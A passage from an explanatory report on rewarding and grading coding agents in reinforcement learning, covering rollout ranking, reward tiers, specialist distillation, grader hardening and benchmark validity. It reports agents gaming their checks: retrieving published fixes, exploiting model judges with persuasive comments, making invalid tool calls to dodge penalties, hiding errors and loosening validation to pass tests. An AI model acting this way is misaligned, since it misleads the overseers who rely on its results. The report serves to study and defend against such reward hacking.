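| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 | A new mechanism where the project already has one |

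The scores and any serious faults place each passing rollout in one of three tiers. The weighted score gives an initial order within a tier, which the grader can change if it gives evidence, and it can leave rollouts tied. The tier and rank then determine a quality factor. For MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of Xiaomi's two models, the factors were:

| Tier | Which rollouts belong to it | Quality factor |
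|---|---|---|
| Top | At least 4 on every criterion, with no severe process fault or unresolved regression | 1 for the best, 0.9 for the rest |
| Middle | All those in neither of the other tiers | From 0.85 down to 0.4, by rank |
| Bottom | An unrequested rewrite, a workaround aimed at the tests, the lowest score for approach, or 2 or less for both minimal changes and side effects | 0.2 |

The software multiplies each passing rollout's advantage by its quality factor. It then scales all the passing advantages up by the same amount, λ, until they add up to their original total:

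**λ = sum of the original passing advantages ÷ sum of the reduced passing advantages**

With simple factors of 1 for A and 0.5 for B and C, the example works out as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the tests | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| After multiplying by the factor | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| After scaling up (λ = 1.5) | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | −0.75 |

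B and C have given up 0.125 between them, and A has gained it. D's advantage hasn't changed. All the passing rollouts start with the same advantage, so the calculation reduces to:

**advantage of a passing rollout = (1 − pass rate) × its factor ÷ the mean factor of the passing rollouts**

If the factors were applied to the rewards instead, the rewards would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean would be 0.5, so the advantages would be 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training would no longer reinforce B and C, and it would discourage D less. If the factors for B and C were slightly below 0.5, both rollouts would have negative advantages. Dong and colleagues also mention PAPO, which adds a correction to the advantages of passing rollouts instead of multiplying them. These corrections also add up to zero, but a large enough one could make a working patch's advantage negative.

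The actual factors for the example would probably be different. If B's sprawling patch counts as an unrequested rewrite, it goes in the bottom tier with a factor of 0.2. C's patch is small and works, and none of the five criteria covers whether its closing report is true. Unless the grader treats the false claim as a severe process fault, C could be second in the top tier with 0.9. The advantages would then be about 0.36 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.32 for C. The method would separate A from B, but training would strongly reinforce C's false claim unless something else penalised it.

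Quality also matters only relative to the other passing rollouts. If only one rollout passes, it gets its full advantage however poor its patch is, and if three equally poor patches pass, each gets its full advantage too. This protects rare successes on hard tasks, but it also lets the agent pick up bad habits on those tasks without correction.

Xiaomi limits λ to 1.5 for Flash so that a single good patch in a poor group doesn't get a very large advantage. With factors of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, λ would be 2.14 without the limit. With the limit, the passing advantages are 0.375, 0.075 and 0.075, which no longer balance D's −0.75. The software then subtracts the new mean from all four rollouts, which gives about 0.43, 0.13, 0.13 and −0.69. The order stays the same, but A's advantage is about three times B's instead of five times.

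A length penalty can give a very long passing rollout a negative advantage, and multiplying that by a quality factor of 0.2 would punish a poor patch less severely. The software therefore sets negative advantages of passing rollouts to 0 before it applies the quality factors.

### Training with and without the ranking

Xiaomi tested the online method by training Flash on coding tasks alone. Each step used 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and the team compared a run with test rewards only against one with ranking and redistribution. A further run applied the quality factors but didn't scale the advantages back up. These are the results on the DeepSWE benchmark after 28 steps, averaged over three attempts per task:

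| | Tests only | Ranking and redistribution | Ranking without scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50.2% | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| Turns per rollout | 132.3 | 111.6 | 143.5 |
| Tokens per rollout | 191,900 | 172,900 | 236,000 |

The tests-only run reached 58.5% at step 20. Its rollouts then grew longer, and more of them hit the length limit. The team stopped the run at step 28 because its pass rate was falling quickly. The run with the full method continued and peaked at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while the full-method run reached 62.5% at step 52.

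Without scaling, the passing advantages fall to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 while D stays at −0.75. The group's sum is then negative, so training mostly pushes the model away from what it did. Over 30 steps, the model's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 without scaling, but only to 0.51 with it. The length of training rollouts grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100 without scaling and to 69,900 with it.

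Separate audits assessed the code from a project maintainer's perspective. In the runs without online grading, the agents increasingly added speculative compatibility code, hid errors, loosened validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These changes raise the chance of passing a test but make the code harder to maintain. Agents trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. In a blind review of 30 DeepSWE tasks at the last shared checkpoint, Claude Opus 5 gave the work of the agent trained with the grader an average of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the agent trained without it. The graded agent's work ranked first in 65% of the reviewed groups, with ties between the two agents split equally.

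The 12-point gap at step 28 overstates the benefit because the baseline run was collapsing. The difference between 58.5% and 63.4% is probably a fairer estimate, although the second figure comes from a longer run. Both runs also averaged the update over all tokens. In its main training, Xiaomi averages within each task to keep responses from growing too quickly, and the baseline might have trained for longer before collapsing with that setting.

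Besides ranking patches, the grader set the reward to 0 for rollouts that had copied a leaked solution, and the software dropped groups whose tests it found to be broken. Some of the gain may have come from these corrections. The blind review used the same five criteria as the training, so it shows that the agent learned what the grader rewarded but doesn't show that programmers prefer the result. The developer was also testing its own method, on one model and with no sign of repeated runs.

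Grading is also slow and expensive. The team's first version used Claude Opus 5 and took about 2,000 seconds per group. Switching to a version of Xiaomi's own larger model cut this to about 600 seconds. The software also grades finished groups while other rollouts are still running. In the main training run of the larger model, all the graders together cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million budget.

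### KwaiKAT's three tiers

KwaiKAT combines rules in three tiers and adds a model judge:

| Part of the reward | Which rollouts it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Core task score | Those that pass every test | The main reward |
| Behaviour constraints | All | Penalties for faults such as bad tool calls |
| Incentives for failed rollouts | Those that fail | Some credit for finding files and passing some tests |
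| Model judge | All, subject to each criterion's exceptions | Reward signals for diagnosis, checking and strategy |

The structure gates the core score and sums the rest. Penalties apply to successes as well as failures, so a clean pass scores higher than a careless one. Unlike Xiaomi's two methods, the incentives give the model something to learn from when every rollout fails. They also reward progress on the bug, so they are less likely than patch or report grades to encourage neat work that doesn't fix it.

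Whether a pass always outranks a failure depends on the size of each part. Leaving out the judge, the condition is:

**core score − largest total penalty > largest incentive for a failure**

If a success has a core score of 1 and a failure 0, and penalties and incentives are each limited to a total of 0.3, the worst success scores 0.7 and the best failure 0.3. But if each faulty call subtracts 0.05 and total penalties have no limit, a success with 15 faulty calls scores 0.25, less than the best failure. KwaiKAT publishes no weights or limits, so outsiders can't check whether every success scores higher than every failure. It also publishes no ablation, in which the developer removes one part of the reward at a time and compares the results.

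KwaiKAT uses PPO, whose critic predicts the reward from each point in a session, so it avoids the problems that come with normalising rewards within a group of rollouts. One reason for this choice is that its harnesses often split a long session into several training samples, for example when they summarise the earlier conversation. These samples share an outcome but start from different points, which makes a group average hard to define. During training, the critic is also given information that the agent doesn't have, such as the final test results and later turns, which makes its predictions more accurate. The developer still has to put the different rewards on a sensible scale, because the critic predicts only their total.

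### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can also train several specialists, each with its own reward, and then merge them into one model. That way, they don't have to decide how to weigh web design against bug fixes in a single reward. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes four specialists trained from the same initial model, for web development, user experience, single-turn questions and software engineering.

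The specialists were trained in quite different ways. For web development, the team used examples that had passed checks on how the page looked and how it responded when a program clicked through it. The software engineering specialist was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and penalties for exceeding the turn limit and for malformed tool calls. The user-experience specialist's training focused more on producing valid tool calls in the formats of different coding products than on communication. The finished model followed those formats 92.7% of the time on average across five products.

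Merging the specialists usually involves distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher. KwaiKAT trains five specialists, including ones for software engineering, terminal use and web coding. The student attempts a task itself, and the specialist for that kind of task acts as teacher by giving its own probabilities for every token along the way. The training loss measures how far apart the two are:

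**loss at one token = Σ student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)**

The sum covers every possible next token. If the student is equally likely to run the tests or submit, while the teacher would run the tests 90% of the time, the loss is about 0.51. It falls to 0 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore gets guidance at every token instead of a single reward for the whole rollout.

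The student may reach situations that the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's guidance is unreliable. KwaiKAT therefore starts by training the student on the teachers' own rollouts. Later, it compares the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens, gives less weight to places where they barely overlap, and ignores the rest of a rollout if the disagreement lasts. For some tasks, Xiaomi instead gives the student the beginning of an existing rollout and has it write only the next turn, so errors can't build up over many turns.

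KwaiKAT reports that distillation avoided the severe performance losses from averaging the specialists' weights, which often improves one area but worsens another. But its published results compare the merged model with other companies' models, not with its own specialists or a single model trained on all the rewards at once.

Xiaomi's figures are also inconclusive. *MiMo-V2.6* gives DeepSWE scores of 72.6% and 65.7% for its larger and smaller models at the end of reinforcement learning, and 71.9% and 67.9% for the finished models. But Dong and colleagues report the second pair for the models straight after reinforcement learning. The scores suggest that distillation had little effect on coding only if the second pair belongs to the finished models.

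These developers assign teachers by type of task, which doesn't help combine several grades for the same task. All four example rollouts are attempts at one bug fix, so they would have the same teacher, and that teacher's reward would have to distinguish A from B and C. A developer could instead train one teacher to write good patches and another to write honest reports, and have the student learn from both. Where the teachers' predictions for the next token differed, the developer would again have to choose how much weight to give each.

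## How are the graders themselves checked?

Graders may give a high score to an agent that has found a way to avoid doing the work, or to one that meets their criteria but writes code that developers wouldn't accept. The agent's developers look for the first problem by attacking their own graders and auditing rollouts. To find the second, they have to compare the scores with the judgement of people who use or maintain the code.

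### Why an extra grader opens a new shortcut

If tests are the only grader, an agent can earn the reward with code that works only on those tests. Adding a model judge that penalises such patches prevents this, but the agent can then also raise its reward by making a patch look good to the judge. A model judge is easier to influence than a test because it reads text that the agent wrote. For example, a confident code comment might convince the judge that the code handles an edge case, even though it couldn't make a failing test pass.

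Training can amplify a judge's weakness even if it rarely matters at first. Suppose a judge greatly overrates 2% of patches. A group of 16 rollouts then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, chance of containing at least one of them. If those patches share a feature, each update makes the agent more likely to produce patches with that feature, and the judge's error rate grows. Random errors do less harm because the agent can't learn to cause them. A judge's average accuracy on ordinary patches is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy during training.

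The way the grades are combined limits how much an agent can gain by fooling a grader. Under the gated sum from the previous section, fooling the patch judge adds at most 0.2 to the reward, and only if the tests pass. With a plain sum, a broken patch that fools the judges can outscore a working one if the tests have too little weight.

Agents can exploit rules too. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a bad score by making an invalid call. An agent can also pass most checks on progress reports by sending empty messages.

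### Attacking the graders before training

Cognition pays human experts to try to get around the graders, then repairs the weaknesses they find. Teo and colleagues call this process reward hardening. Several rounds exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly reduced the number of wrong solutions that passed. Teo and colleagues describe these results as early and give no figures.

For SWE-2, Cognition also repeatedly hardened its graders using earlier checkpoints of the model (versions saved during training). It doesn't explain the procedure, but the idea is sensible. A checkpoint has already learned from the reward, so its shortcuts are probably closer than a person's guesses to what the next version will try. It can also attempt thousands of tasks. But it may miss a trick that only a more capable model would find, and people may be better at recognising a solution that is technically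 acceptable but useless.

In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi focused on agents that obtain the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on examples in which it recognises this as a mistake, corrects it and returns to the task. The team then cleared the sandboxes of material that could reveal the solution, restricted network access and told the agent not to look for existing fixes.

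A separate "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the cleaned sandboxes. It found many exploits that the team hadn't seen in training and that the clean-up procedures didn't cover. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi continued until the hack agent found no working exploit in any sandbox. The model could still find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed, so the team kept auditing rollouts during training.

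Xiaomi applies similar checks to its office-style tasks, where model judges grade much of the work. The team writes solutions that look right but don't do the task, then checks whether they score well. It also adds criteria that penalise changes to unrelated files or databases. A reviewing agent then examines attempts by models of different ability to find criteria that accept incomplete work or reject valid work.

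### Catching cheats during training

Because Xiaomi's online grader sets the reward to 0 for a rollout that copied a leaked solution, training discourages the copying instead of reinforcing it, but only if the grader detects it. Suppose copying always passes the tests, the grader catches a share c of copied solutions, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. Copying earns 1 − c on average and honest work earns p, so copying pays if:

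**c < 1 − p**

To make honest work the better choice, the grader has to catch more than 10% of copied solutions on a task that the agent solves honestly 90% of the time, and more than 80% on a task that it solves honestly 20% of the time. Removing the opportunity to cheat is therefore most important on hard tasks, which are also where an agent has most to learn.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both of its models. One training step contains about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The figure includes only the cheating that Xiaomi's own audits detected. If the audits detected half of it, the true share could be almost 4%. Xiaomi reports no comparable run without these defences, so we can't tell how much cheating they prevented.

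### When benchmark runs look up the answer

The same exploit can inflate the benchmark scores that developers use to judge their training. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Cursor's Naman Jain, describes an auditing agent that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each problem and the full rollout, but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history.

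Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness that hides the later history and blocks most internet access:

| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
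| Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a known fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points. It lost only 14 points under the strict harness, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without the known fix. Some of the lost points may not reflect cheating, because the strict harness also prevents an agent from reading documentation on the web.

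Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for its own model. The study covers benchmark runs, so it doesn't show that Composer learned to look up fixes in training. But an agent that looked up a fix during training would pass the tests, and a reward based only on tests would reinforce looking it up as strongly as debugging.

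The size of the effect also depends on the model and the prompt. GPT models generally had smaller gaps, and models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Developers comparing models or rewards should therefore keep the prompt and harness the same, and read some of the rollouts.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Even an honest patch that passes every test may not be good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. Five AI models had written the patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

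The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They decided whether to accept the patch or request changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to include any.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

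After this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A simple 95% margin around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted score in the example could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The gap remains across that range, but "half" is a rough figure.

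The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly fix the reported problem.
- **Other code:** the patch fixes the problem but breaks something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the last group is about quality in the narrow sense. The other two contain wrong patches that passed the tests, so better tests could catch some of them without a model judge. The mix of groups also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

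METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025. METR found weaker evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, and this result disappeared when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released.

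The study is good evidence that a training reward based only on tests leaves out much of what maintainers want. It doesn't show that rubrics or model judges would capture what's missing, since METR didn't test them.

### Benchmarks that combine tests with rubrics

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided each task's criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less serious points of quality. The scoring works much like a gated reward. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

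| What the benchmark checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to a patch's function names or error wording |
| Regressions and tidiness | The project's own build, lint and style commands |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail when run on the original, broken code |
| Scope | Limits on files and patch size, sometimes with a model judge |
| Code quality | A model judge marks the patch against a written criterion |

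Adapting the tests keeps correct patches from failing because of a naming mismatch. But it also makes the test grader depend on a model's judgement, and a careless adaptation could let a wrong patch pass.

The quality criteria can catch flaws that tests of behaviour miss. For example, one task asks for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, the lines of one warning would go to different places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch fails.

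A rubric's author first acts as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to earn a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's agent Devin then looks for further exploits. Next, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric is too strict. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to earn scores spread between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric separates good work from mediocre. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random selection themselves.

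Cognition's main claim for this process is an 81% reduction in errors, but Lu and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their summary reports an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that the graders accept fewer wrong solutions. The main text reports 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which also covers valid solutions that the graders reject. Both figures are relative, so the reduction could be from 20% to 3.8% or from 1% to 0.19%. SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to beat on this measure, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

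A high score may not predict a merge. Having maintainers write the criteria is a good start, but Lu and colleagues don't report a blind test like METR's, in which maintainers review patches without seeing the scores. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. Another maintainer of the same project might therefore well choose different blockers.

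*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) applies a similar combination to work other than fixing bugs. The Scale AI benchmark has 284 tasks: 124 questions about a codebase, 90 requests to write tests and 70 requests to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. The rubrics average about 10 to 17 criteria per task. A solution passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion and passes any executable checks.

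For test writing, the software runs the agent's tests on working code, then again after replacing the relevant function with an empty version. Useful tests should pass the first time and fail the second. For reorganised code, the project's tests check that nothing has broken, and a judge looks for faults such as old functions left beside their replacements. On the tests alone, every model compared in a common harness would pass 60% to 80% of these tasks, but their pass rates on the mandatory rubric criteria are about 15 to 40 points lower.

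Software engineers wrote the SWE Atlas rubrics and a reference solution that passes every check. Three other experts then audited each task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This protects against one author's preferences, but the auditors can share those preferences and don't necessarily maintain the project.

### Benchmarks from companies that sell models

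Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The requests are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters, so the agent has to work out more of what the user wants. Cursor measures accuracy, token use, waiting time and cost, and regularly replaces tasks as its engineers' work changes.

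CursorBench is therefore closer to the product than a collection of old public bug reports, and an agent can't find the solutions on the web. But the tasks come from one company's engineers, and Cursor both chooses them and runs the tests. It also sells one of the models it ranks, Composer, which it trains in the same harness. Cognition is in a similar position with FrontierCode, since it sells SWE-2. METR doesn't sell models, and Scale AI is a data company that doesn't make coding agents.

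One rough check for a home advantage is to compare how much a model gained over its base model on the company's own benchmark and on others. These are the gains in percentage points:

| | Company's own benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 over Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench: 25.3 | SWE-bench Multilingual: 8.6; Terminal-Bench: 14.4 |
| SWE-2 over Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main: 5.8 | DeepSWE 1.1: 4.5; Terminal-Bench 2.1: 4.5; Terminal-Bench 4: 5.8 |

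SWE-2 gained about as much on other benchmarks as on Cognition's own, so there's little sign that Cognition's benchmark favours its model. Composer 2 gained far more on CursorBench than on public benchmarks. This could mean that CursorBench measures useful skills that public benchmarks miss, or that Composer 2 was trained on work that closely resembles it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

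Outsiders can't easily settle such questions for FrontierCode. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them, though it lets other developers use the evaluation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Scale AI has published the tasks, harness and judge prompts for SWE Atlas, so others can check its results, but developers can also train for that benchmark more easily.

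### Validating a model judge

A developer can start by having the judge mark the same work several times. When Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 mark the same 30 answers in five separate runs, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. This test measures consistency but not accuracy, because a judge could make the same mistake in every run. Three different models agreed less often when they marked the same answers.

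The next step is to compare the judge with people. Simple agreement can be misleading when most work passes. Suppose 90% of closing messages are truthful. A judge that approves every message agrees with people 90% of the time, although it never catches a false claim. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

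Chance agreement for this judge is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another judge approves 90% of messages, the same share as people do, and agrees with people on 95% of them. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

SWE Atlas compared three candidate judges with human graders on 200 rubric items. Agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which the team then chose as the judge. These values are high, but the answers came from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so those two models were partly grading their own work. The comparison also tests only whether people and models apply a criterion in the same way, not whether the criterion matters to a maintainer.

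A judge used for training also has to rank rollouts of the same task correctly. Developers should keep comparing its verdicts with people's as training proceeds. Two hundred verdicts on the first checkpoint's patches may be poor evidence of how well the judge grades patches from an agent trained for hundreds of updates to get high scores from it.

The strongest safeguard is a held-out grader, which scores the agent's work but never affects its reward. Suppose a developer tracks the training judge and a panel of programmers, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

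| Training step | Training judge | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

For the first 100 steps, both scores rise and the work is probably improving. After that, the judge's score keeps rising while the programmers' score falls. The agent may be exploiting the judge, or improving something the programmers don't value. In either case, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and examine the patches where the judge's and programmers' scores differ most.

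A held-out grader should differ substantially from the training grader. Another model with the same rubric may miss the same errors, and it can't reveal that a criterion was wrong from the start. Xiaomi's blind review of its ranking method was only partly independent because it used the same five criteria as the training. People, or tests written by a separate team, provide a better check.

A held-out grader also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or adjust a reward. For example, Cursor tracked performance on CursorBench tasks during training. If it used those results to make such choices, the final score would be somewhat inflated. Raghavendra and colleagues ask developers to treat SWE Atlas as a held-out signal because models could overfit to its repositories or the wording of its rubrics.

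### What grading costs

Grading took 12.7% of Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning budget for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, its larger model. That figure covers grading during the run, so it probably leaves out much of the earlier work of cleaning and attacking the sandboxes.

Running every grader five times would have raised Xiaomi's total cost by about half, or $1.3 million. Doing this for only a random 2% of rollouts would have added about 1% and still shown which criteria gave unstable results.

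Careful human work is much harder to scale. At 40 hours per task, the 150 FrontierCode tasks took at least 6,000 hours. The same effort for the 7,249 tasks in Nebius's training set would take about 290,000 hours, which is over a century of full-time work for one person. Developers can check a benchmark or a sample of training tasks this carefully, but they have to rely on automated audits for most of the rest.

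An online grader can also fail during training. Xiaomi once had to restart the training of its larger model because the grader had become unreachable over the network. When the grader returns an unusable result, the software uses the test-based advantages instead, so the run continues. But if this happened often, the agent would be training largely on tests again, so developers need to track how often it happens.
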